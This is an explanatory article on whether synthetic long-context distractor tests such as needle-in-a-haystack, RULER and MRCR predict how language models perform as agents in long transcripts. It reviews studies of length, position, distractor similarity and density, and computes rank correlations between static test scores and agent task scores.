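# Whether synthetic distractor tests predict behavior in long agentic transcripts

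## What is a synthetic distractor test, and what is a long agent transcript?

A synthetic distractor test measures how well a language model does a task surrounded by text the model does not need. The tester poses the task on its own, poses it again inside ten thousand or several hundred thousand tokens of other material, and compares the scores. AI developers publish these results when they release a model. Developers and safety evaluators also use them to judge how the model will behave as an agent, working for hours as its context fills with its own actions, their results and other people's messages. They reason that a model that copes with 200,000 tokens of filler should also cope with an agent transcript of that length, but whether it does depends largely on what the two kinds of text contain.

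Testers add two kinds of text to a model's input. Padding only makes the input longer. A distractor resembles the text the task requires, so the model may use it by mistake. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, uses both. In one example, the question was what writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The needle, which is the text required for the task, was a sentence recommending writing every week. One distractor was a sentence about a college professor who had recommended writing every day. The essays around these sentences were padding.

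### Tokens, agents and transcripts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, and its context window is the most text it can take. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025), the GPT‑4.1 release expanded the company's context window from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, enough for more than eight copies of the code of React, a widely used library for building web pages.

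A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the scaffold, lets it act in repeated steps. At each step, the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a terminal, a browser or an email account, and the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the model to read. The transcript, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the full record of the run, with its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and messages. The context can be long before the agent has done anything. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the tools for coding, web search, customer service and other tasks all at once. The tools alone took up nearly 64,000 tokens, and the user's request and the history of the run could bring the total close to 128,000.

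A long run can outgrow the context window, so that the context no longer holds the full transcript. The usual remedy is compaction, which frees room by replacing the earlier part of the transcript with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that each compaction can lose details, such as why a fix failed. The announcement also introduces an experimental alternative for the company's coding agent, in which the model can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

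### The needle test and its successors

Greg Kamradt devised the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. Earlier research had found that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input, and The Decoder reported that Kamradt and two others wanted to see whether OpenAI's new GPT-4 Turbo did too. Kamradt gave the model essays by Paul Graham, inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked about it. *LLM Context Length Testing*, the slides of the results, shows a grid of fifteen context lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, by fifteen depths in the document. GPT-4's recall began to fail in the longest contexts when the sentence was between a tenth and half of the way down. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, tested on a 35-by-35 grid with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, became progressively less accurate as the context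 grew. Each cell in such a grid is based on very few trials, and *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that GPT-4 found the same sentence every time between 60,000 and 120,000 tokens.

That argument is now outdated. By April 2025, even the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family found the needle at every position in contexts of up to 1 million tokens. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that most current models score above 98%, which is why the Sabiá-4 developers switched to a harder test.

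*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) varied the task in the haystack test. In some of its thirteen tasks, the model had to find one of several needles of the same form, with the others serving as distractors; in the extreme version, the haystack was made entirely of needles. In another task, the model had to follow a chain of assignments scattered through the text (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, X3 equals X2) and list every variable with the value 12345. Other tasks required finding the most frequent words in a long list, or answering a question from one relevant paragraph among many irrelevant ones. Almost all of the 17 models tested had near-perfect scores on the plain needle test, but almost all scored lower on the new tasks as the text grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% to 81.2%. All the models had a claimed window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half passed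 at that length, which meant beating the small Llama 2 model's score at 4,000 tokens.

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check whether tracking variables or counting words is a good proxy for real work, because they lacked realistic long tasks that were easy to grade. They advised against preferring RULER to more realistic tests.

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, came from Google, and OpenAI released an open version in 2025. The tester builds a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing, such as a riddle about cars or a formal letter about erasers. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the responses, such as the sixth riddle about cars, with a random string of characters in front. A program measures how closely the output matches the original and scores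 it zero if the string is missing. The other riddles about cars are especially confusing distractors because only their order distinguishes them from the right one.

In *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), no model tested scored above 0.256 out of 1 on MRCR, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with eight needles at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8% in the longer range. MRCR has several versions, so the scores from the two sources aren't directly comparable. Still, this test too has little room left to measure improvement in the best models.

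### Why testers pad

Padding makes the input longer without changing the task, so a drop in score points to length rather than a harder problem. Chroma's researchers contrast this with Graphwalks, an OpenAI test that fills the context with a network of linked codes and has the model trace routes through it. A longer context in Graphwalks means a bigger network, so either the length or the added difficulty could cause a failure. In their own experiments, the researchers kept the needle and question fixed and varied the surrounding text, testing eight input lengths and eleven needle positions.

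The tester also knows the right answer in advance, provided the haystack does not contain another one. To check for other answers, Chroma's researchers searched their haystacks for the passages closest in meaning to the question and read the top ten themselves.

Synthetic tests are also cheaper to run than agent tasks. Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, spent about $1,500 generating 1,000 test items of about 10,000 tokens each, and about $500 running ten models on all of them. The runs cost at most five cents per answer. Li and colleagues estimate that a single pass of seven models over about 500 agent tasks costs nearly $7,800, or a little over two dollars per task per model. Part of the gap comes from the longer contexts that agent tasks naturally involve.

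### Two contexts of 200,000 tokens

Two contexts can each be 200,000 tokens long, about the length of a thick novel. One holds several dozen essays, the sentence about the sandwich, and a question at the end.

A long agent transcript might record a coding session like this hypothetical but typical one. A user asks an agent to find out why a shop's invoices show the wrong sales tax, and adds a few minutes later that the invoice format must not change because another program reads the invoices. The agent spends half an hour looking through the code. It opens the tax module and runs the tests, and four fail. It edits the module, after which two of the four pass but a fifth test breaks. It undoes half the edit and opens the module again. The user then corrects an earlier statement, saying that the rates come from the new table, not the old one. By the time the agent has to choose its next command,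 the scaffold has cut a very long test log down to its last lines and replaced the first half hour of the session with a summary.

The essays in the synthetic test were written by people who had nothing to do with it. The agent wrote much of its transcript itself, and the computer and the user wrote most of the rest in reply, so if the agent guessed wrong earlier, that guess is now part of what it reads. Li and colleagues count this mixture of sources among the main differences between agent contexts and existing long-context tests, most of which consist of documents and a question.

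A tester can shuffle the essays or remove half of them without changing the right answer. Doing the same to the transcript would make it incoherent, because later steps depend on earlier ones. The agent's second edit makes sense only if you know which test its first edit broke, and the user's correction makes sense only if you know the statement it corrects.

Facts in the transcript also go out of date. The sandwich is the right answer throughout the synthetic test, but the tax module appears twice in the transcript, before and after the edits, and nothing marks the earlier copy as outdated. That copy was correct until the agent changed the file, whereas an ordinary distractor was never correct. (Chroma's set has one small imitation of this, a sentence about advice that the writer used to think best, "but not anymore.") Instructions go out of date too, often only in part. The correction about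 the rates leaves the original request and the format rule in force. OpenAI writes that its models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes mistook this kind of message for a new goal and dropped what the user had asked for earlier.

In the needle test, the model learns what to look for from the question at the end of the essays. An agent has to notice without a cue that the rule about the format applies to the command it is about to write, and that command then changes the files and everything that follows. The needle test is a static test: the tester fixes the whole context before the model gives its one short answer, and every model reads the same text. Two agents working on the tax problem will have different contexts by the 200,000th token, partly because of their own actions.

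The scaffold has also edited the agent's transcript, whereas a synthetic test keeps everything the tester put among the essays. If the summary of the agent's first half hour left out the rule about the format, the agent can't retrieve that rule unless the scaffold kept the original where the agent can search it.

The distinction between the two is less clear than it looks in the example. Transcripts also contain padding. An agent with 64,000 tokens of tool definitions in its context will need only a few of those tools for any one task. Testers can make some parts of a synthetic text depend on others, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their chained variables. Conversation and tool use are harder to add, and Mai and Attia list both as missing from their own collection.

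### Three senses of "predict"

People who say that a padded test predicts how agents behave may mean that it ranks models correctly, so that the better model on the test is also the better agent. A developer choosing between two models needs this ranking. They may instead mean that the test predicts how much a given model's performance drops as its transcript grows from 20,000 tokens to 200,000, which a company needs to know when deciding how long an agent may run before a person checks on it. Or they may mean that the test reveals the kinds of failure that will occur. This may matter most to a safety evaluator, since an agent that loses track of a prohibition is a different problem from one that miscounts.

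A test can do one of these and not the others, and Pan and Williams's results include an example. They took nested arithmetic problems (such as finding the larger of 4 and the sum of 2 and 1) and wrapped each in a story of about 10,000 tokens. The story never states the intermediate results, so the model has to work them out and keep track of them. For five of their models, they also list MRCR scores at a similar length. The table gives all scores in percent, and its last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

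| Model | MRCR, 8 needles | Bare arithmetic | Same arithmetic in a story | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 100.0 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| o4-mini | 63.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3 | 100.0 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51.6 | 81.7 | 47.2 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 6.4 |

MRCR ranks the five models almost exactly as the story task does. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places, and their MRCR scores are 0.3 points apart. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models on a scale from -1 to 1, is 0.9. But MRCR doesn't predict how much each model's score drops on the story task. GPT-4.1 has the worst MRCR score and the smallest drop. This is partly because it starts with a lower score, but it also keeps 83% of that score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps 55%. MRCR also couldn't have revealed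 that models lose track of a number they had to work out themselves, because it doesn't require them to work anything out. Five models are a small sample, and both tests are static, so even the close match in rankings only shows agreement between two synthetic tests.

A synthetic test can also expose a real, rather odd failure without ranking models. Hsieh and colleagues gave the model Yi-34B 128,000 tokens of words and asked for the most common ones. Over 80% of its output was text copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt, which it never did with short inputs. Most of the other models copied much less.

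Two models can rank in one order on a synthetic test and in the opposite order on agent tasks. Li and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 80.0 on MRCR and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 35.5. On agent tasks with the full set of tools, Gemini averages 32.4 and Claude averages 45.0.

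## What makes distracting text hard to ignore?

Surrounding a task with 100,000 tokens of other text makes the input longer, may put the needle far from the question, and may add text that resembles the needle. A lower score alone doesn't show which change caused it. The cause matters because an agent transcript can be as long as a padded test but contain far more text that resembles what the agent needs, such as old versions of a file. Researchers have therefore varied one feature at a time: the length of the input, the position of the needle, the similarity of the distractors to the needle, and the share of the context that distractors take up (their density).

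### Length

The cleanest way to test the effect of length is to add text that can't distract the model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) worked towards this in stages in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, such as school maths and multiple-choice questions, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between each problem's facts and its question. In a separate run, they had the model copy out the facts and the question exactly, to check whether it could still find them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

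Essays might distract a model, so the researchers next used blank spaces as filler. Llama and a second small model, Mistral, still lost at least 7% on every task. Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the model couldn't take any information from it. The model then had the same usable text as in the short version, but the facts were 30,000 positions further from the question. Llama's score fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on the maths problems and from 97% to 47% on adding up three numbers from a list of fifty. Distraction can't explain these losses. Du and colleagues link them to training, in which models see some distances between tokens much more often than others.

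Shortening the input restored much of the lost accuracy. When Mistral's model first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from the copy alone, its maths score with inputs of about 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and 1 point on the multiple-choice questions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. Claude lost 6 points on the maths but 68 on the multiple-choice questions. The 68-point drop is so different from the other results that it may have a cause other than weaker reasoning.

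Tests of current models have used much longer contexts. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave models the reference lists of real scientific papers, mixed with filler, and asked questions such as whether a chain of citations connects two of the papers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens, 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions per length, the experiment was too small to rule out that Gemini's 11-point decline was real. The number of reasoning steps had a clearer effect. At 200,000 tokens, Gemini scored 83% to 87% when the chain had up to 16 papers and 59% when it had 32.

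### Position

Du and colleagues also moved the facts to right before the question, after all the blank spaces. Performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral's model, so the distance between the facts and the question does not fully explain the drop.

Position can still matter, as the early needle tests suggested. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang et al., 2025) filled the entire context with invented biographies of about 100 tokens each, then placed the biographies needed for the question at different depths while keeping the length and the task the same. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, was worse at calculating the age difference between two people when their biographies were in the middle. The pattern was weaker when it only had to look up one fact about one person. Chroma, which also used a simple lookup, found no notable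 difference between eleven needle positions. Position seems to matter more when the task is hard for the model.

According to *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), text that is hard to use may still be necessary, so it is a mistake to conclude, as some people have, that the middle is the best part to cut when a context gets too long. If this is right, a scaffold that trims the middle of a transcript to save room could make a difficult task impossible.

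### Similarity

A few close imitations of the needle can do more harm than a great deal of unrelated text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (128,000 tokens) and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each a run of five strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair in the middle. They scattered the decoys through the list in one version and put them next to the correct run in another. They repeated the experiment with the words of real documents, using runs of six to ten words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each model's reasoning effort set to high.

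| Model | Random strings, no decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys clustered | Real documents, no decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 1 | 98 | 61 | 49 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 0 | 70 | 36 | 36 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 2 | 64 | 6 | 11 | 56 |

Eight scattered decoys reduced Opus 4.6's score from near-perfect to near-zero, but the same eight did no harm when placed next to the target. Jain and Velingker suspect that the cluster forms a distinctive region that draws the model to the right place. That would explain why most scores with clustered decoys are higher than scores with none. In real documents, the drop from scattered decoys was much smaller, at 12 points for Opus and zero for GPT-5.4.

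Jain and Velingker capped each answer, including the reasoning, at 16,000 tokens, and the near-zero scores came mainly from models running out of tokens. The decoys may have made the search too slow to finish rather than leading the models to a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 did better with a higher cap, but it still scored lower with decoys than without them.

The same task shows why the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has to search. With shorter strings, 60,000 of them fit into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, even though its answer could be up to 128,000 tokens long.

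Chroma's experiments used ordinary sentences. Its researchers tested 18 models with the needle about the classmate's writing advice and zero, one or four distractors. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the input. One of the most harmful distractors was a sentence about advice from a classmate "back in high school", which differs from the needle in little more than the school. When they failed, Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

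Chroma also found that all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding essays were shuffled. A transcript has a logical order, so it may be harder to ignore than shuffled padding of the same length. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs hurt performance, because it sells retrieval software, which developers use to give a model a small amount of relevant text instead of everything. It published its code but presents most of the results as charts with few exact figures.

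Other researchers have compared similar and unrelated text of the same length. In *MUDDLE* (2026), documents on the same topic as the source lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than random documents did. With random documents, the model scored close to what it did without distractors. The difference between the two kinds of document was small and varied between models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect for small open models. On analogy problems, they scored 52.3% with low-similarity distractors and 21.0% with high-similarity ones. On maths problems, the scores were 87.8% and 79.7%.

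GraphNIAH is an exception, because the type of filler had no clear effect. Tran and Saparov filled the context with computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or more citation networks. One possible reason for the result is that every context already contained at least one citation network besides the one the model had to search. Adding more may make little difference once a few are present.

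### Density and the first drop of ink

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured the effect of each additional lookalike passage. Each context contained one passage with the answer to a factual question, and the rest consisted of other passages of 100 to 150 tokens. Some of these were hard distractors, Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that did not contain the answer. The others were easy filler, a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. They raised the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100% while keeping the context length fixed, and did this at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They tested four open models on four sets of questions, with 200 questions per setting.

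The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one set, Natural Questions, at 128,000 tokens. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5 | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 35.0 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 29.0 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 29.5 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
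| 100% | 23.0 | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |
| Part of the total loss that came with the first 10% | 82% | 58% | 63% | 50% |

If every distractor did equal harm, the first 10% would cause a tenth of the loss. Here it caused between half and four-fifths. Hard distractors making up 1% of a context this long amount to only about ten passages, and those were enough to cost the smallest model 20 points. (With 200 questions, a score can be several points off by chance, so the small rises in the table mean little.)

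The easy filler could exaggerate the effect. With no hard distractors, the passage with the answer stands out because it is the only one that isn't about grass and sky. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with random Wikipedia passages as the filler. Llama-3.1-8B's score still fell from 82.5% to 66.0% when hard distractors replaced 10% of the filler, and only a little further, to 62.5%, when they replaced all of it.

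The pattern isn't universal. On PopQA, another set of questions, the largest model scored 98.0% with no hard distractors, 94.0% with 10% and 80.0% with 100%, so most of the drop came after the first 10%. In contexts of only 4,000 tokens, the first 10% didn't lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* also reports that the small model Qwen3-4B's score on maths problems fell faster as distractors were added, from 96.5% with one to 90.5% with twenty and 80.0% with fifty. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that the gap between hard and random distractors kept growing as more were added to a needle test.

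Gao and colleagues also tested whether removing distractors restores the lost accuracy. They started with two contexts of 131,000 tokens, one with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, the other with the proportions reversed. They removed hard distractors in steps from the first and random passages from the second. As the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both, which suggests that most of the gain came from the shorter input. Removing hard distractors had a clear advantage only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the first context and 97% of the second.

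The biography experiment by Yang and colleagues also tested density. They varied how many of the other biographies included the kind of fact the question required, again keeping the length and task fixed. Accuracy fell strongly as density rose, and more so in the age calculation than in the simple lookup. They show these results in a heat map without exact figures, but they give numbers for a related comparison. Accuracy was higher when Paul Graham's essays replaced the other biographies, with a gap of only 7.9% in the simplest lookup but 88.9% in the hardest version.

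### Why a few distractors can do so much

Distracting text is hard to ignore partly because of how language models use their context. To produce the next token, a model scores every earlier token for its relevance at that moment. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and tokens with more weight have more influence on the output. This process is called attention, and the formula that turns scores into weights is called softmax. Softmax raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so a token whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.718 times as much weight.

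The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that the needle is a single token with a score of 12 and that the context also contains 100,000 filler tokens with a score of 0. Since *e* to the power of 12 is about 162,755 and *e* to the power of 0 is 1, the needle's weight is

162,755 / (162,755 + 100,000) = 62%.

If we then add distractors with a score of 11, just below the needle's, each contributes *e* to the power of 11 to the sum, about as much as 59,874 filler tokens.

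| Distractors with a score of 11 | Weight of the needle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 2.6% |

The first ten distractors reduce the weight on the needle by 43 points, and the next ninety reduce it by only 16 more, because little weight is left to lose. The first tenth of the distractors accounts for about 73% of the total loss, which is within the 50% to 82% range in Gao and colleagues' results on Natural Questions.

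Gao and colleagues derive the same shape in general. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the needle's weight is

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*).

Here *a* is the distractors' total weight relative to the needle's if all of them were easy, *b* is the same quantity if all of them were hard, and *c* covers the rest of the prompt. As *p* rises, the needle's weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and the curve bends more sharply when the ratio *b*/*a* is larger. To estimate that ratio, the researchers measured scores in the small part of Llama-3.1-8B's attention that finds relevant passages. On average, a token in a hard distractor had about 340 times the weight of a token in the easy filler. At that ratio, hard distractors that make up 10% of the text have 97% of the distractors' total weight.

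The toy example gives every distractor the same score, but real scores vary. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) treats this variation as random. The more distractors there are, the higher the best of them is likely to score, and a single very high score is enough to cause trouble. For accuracy to stay high, the needle's score has to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of 2 ln *N*, where *N* is the number of distractors that could plausibly compete with it. This is about 3.0 standard deviations of the distractors' scores for a hundred such distractors and about 4.3 for ten thousand. In this model too, the number of lookalikes matters more than the number of tokens.

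The toy example also leaves out several things that matter in real models. Attention weight doesn't directly determine accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of the Natural Questions correctly when the answer was surrounded only by hard distractors. A real model also computes attention many times, across many layers, and can recover in one place what it missed in another.

The toy example's largest omission is the effect of length itself. In the example, removing all 100,000 filler tokens while keeping a hundred distractors raises the needle's weight only from 2.60% to 2.65%. But when Gao and colleagues removed random passages and kept the hard distractors, accuracy rose. Masked filler has no weight, so in the toy example it would cause no loss, yet Du and colleagues measured large losses.

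An attempted fix failed in a similar way. Gao and colleagues divided all the scores by 0.9 before applying softmax, which increases the needle's advantage over the distractors. In the example with ten distractors, this raises the needle's weight from 19% to 22%. But the change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at every density, probably because the model had learned to work with the original setting.

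### From separate causes to a transcript

These experiments can establish a cause because they change one feature and hold the rest fixed. If a model loses 20 points when a tester swaps random passages for similar ones of the same length, the similarity caused the loss, at least for that model and task. The cause is rarely clear from a recording of an agent's failure. If an agent forgets a rule after 200,000 tokens, the length, a similar rule elsewhere or an earlier mistake could have caused it.

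However, these effects don't simply add up. Removing hard distractors helped very little while many remained, but a good deal once almost none did. In a transcript, the length, the number of lookalikes and the distance to the original instructions all grow together, and none of these experiments varied them together in an agent's run. Most of the detailed curves also come from small open models. Results on stronger models are less consistent: Opus 4.6's performance collapsed with eight decoys, while GraphNIAH found that the type of filler had no clear effect. All the experiments measure whether the model gets a task right, so they don't show whether padding changes what it refuses to do.

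These papers also don't establish how many lookalikes a real transcript contains, or how closely they resemble the right answer. In the sales tax example, the outdated copy of the module was much closer to the current one than a Wikipedia passage from a keyword search is to the right answer. If Gao and colleagues' curve holds for such cases, a handful of old copies could cause most of the harm. A test padded only with unrelated text would then measure the model at 0% hard distractors, just before the steepest part of the curve. Few long transcripts are likely to be free of hard distractors.

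## Do models that do well on synthetic tests also do well as agents?

A developer who chooses between models by their scores on a padded test assumes that the test ranks them as real work would. Researchers can check this by giving the same models both kinds of task and comparing the two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). To calculate it, rank the *n* models from best to worst on each test, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and put the squared differences into the formula

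ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

ρ is −1 for exactly opposite rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two neighbors swapped places among Pan and Williams's five models, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. ρ depends only on the order of the models, so a lead of 0.3 points counts as much as a lead of 30. Models with equal scores share the average of their ranks, and the formula then needs a small correction.

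### Synthetic tests and realistic documents

The first large comparison, *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), tested models on documents rather than as agents. Its long-input tasks fell into seven categories, including summarizing novels and court cases, answering questions from retrieved passages, and writing answers with citations. *HELMET* evaluated 59 models and, for the 35 trained to follow instructions, calculated rank correlations between synthetic and realistic tasks at 128,000 tokens. The original needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with any realistic task, and the average RULER score had correlations below 0.85.

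Yen and colleagues call these correlations weak. A correlation of 0.8 would count as strong in many fields, but it means less here because the models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and almost any test can separate the weakest of such a group from the strongest. A developer usually has to choose between models that are much closer in ability.

Test scores tracked scores on realistic tasks more closely when the text surrounding the answer was more distracting. The version of RULER that surrounds the needle with similar needles tracked them better than the plain version. Questions about Wikipedia passages tracked them better still when all the other passages came from a search for the same question. This fits the finding that a few similar passages can hurt performance more than a lot of unrelated text.

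Models also ranked differently across the realistic tasks. A model's rank at writing answers with citations, or at learning a new task from thousands of examples, did little to predict its rank in the other categories, so no single test, synthetic or not, could have predicted its rank in all of them.

### Saturation

The needle test predicted poorly partly because most models scored close to either 100% or zero. A test is saturated when too many models reach the top for it to separate them. The table shows scores out of 100 for seven of the models at 128,000 tokens.

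| Model | Needle test | Questions from retrieved passages | Ranking passages by relevance | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
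| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Five models have perfect needle scores, but their scores for answers with citations range from 2.4 to 44.3. When scores differ only slightly, the ranking depends on one or two test items and is mostly noise.

A later experiment shows the same problem. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Llama-3-8B that differed only in how they represent a token's position in the text. At 64,000 tokens, all three scored above 99% on RULER's needle test, but their scores for summarizing long documents were 6.9, 11.1 and 30.9. General ability doesn't explain the gap, because the three were within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The needle test separated the models only when it was harder. At 256,000 tokens, they scored 57.0%, 60.5% and 78.5%, in the same order as their summarization scores.

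Developers can delay saturation only temporarily by making a test longer or its distractors more similar to the target. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has near-perfect scores on MRCR.

### From documents to agents

Summarizing a novel is still a static task. Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they ran ten models both on static tests and as agents. The agents searched the web, fixed code, worked in a terminal, answered maths questions about long documents and handled customer service requests. Li and colleagues don't report rank correlations, but their published scores are enough to calculate them. In the table, each model's rank is in brackets, and the agent score is the reported average when the model's context included the tools for every kind of task.

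| Model | MRCR | HELMET | Agent tasks | *d*² for MRCR | *d*² for HELMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1 (2) | 51.6 (2) | 47.1 (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.5 (6) | 49.2 (4) | 45.0 (2) | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.3 (7) | 50.4 (3) | 39.1 (3) | 16 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.2 (8) | 48.0 (5) | 37.0 (4) | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Next | 27.9 (10) | 26.3 (9) | 32.6 (5) | 25 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 (1) | 63.1 (1) | 32.4 (6) | 25 | 25 |
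| Qwen3-235B | 40.6 (4) | 40.8 (6) | 30.9 (7) | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 (3) | 27.8 (8) | 30.5 (8) | 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2 (5) | 36.9 (7) | 29.7 (9) | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8 (9) | 12.9 (10) | 26.1 (10) | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 150 | 52 |

With ten models, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 990, so ρ is 1 − 900/990, or 0.09, for MRCR and 1 − 312/990, or 0.68, for HELMET. A model's rank on MRCR is therefore almost useless for predicting its rank as an agent. Li and colleagues averaged the agent scores by type of task. Giving each of the seven agent benchmarks equal weight instead changes the correlations only slightly, to 0.15 for MRCR and 0.76 for HELMET.

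The same ten models also did the tasks with only the tools that each type of task needed. All the static tests predicted the models' ranking better in that simpler setting. The table includes a third static test that Li and colleagues used, LongBench v2, which consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code.

| Static test | Correlation with agent scores, relevant tools only | Correlation with agent scores, all tools |
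|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| LongBench v2 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| HELMET | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The maths questions show that the correlation between a synthetic test and an agent task can depend heavily on which tools the models have. Of all the agent tasks, these questions are the closest to a static test, because the model mainly has to find numbers in long documents and calculate with them. MRCR scores had a correlation of 0.70 with maths scores when the models had only the relevant tools, and −0.19 when they had all the tools. Much of the change came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose maths score fell from 61.3% to 24.0%, moving it from second place to last.

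Li and colleagues' own analysis is more pessimistic about static tests in general. For every pair of models, they calculated how far apart the scores were on a static test and on a type of agent task, then correlated these distances. The correlations were weak for all three static tests, except for a moderate one between MRCR and the maths questions. But they used absolute distances, which don't show which model scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 44.5 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MRCR and 12.6 points below it on the agent tasks, and their method treats this pair just as it would if Gemini were ahead on both. That doesn't help a developer who wants to know which model is better. Rank correlation keeps the direction, and by that measure HELMET did reasonably well and MRCR did not.

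### How little a handful of models can prove

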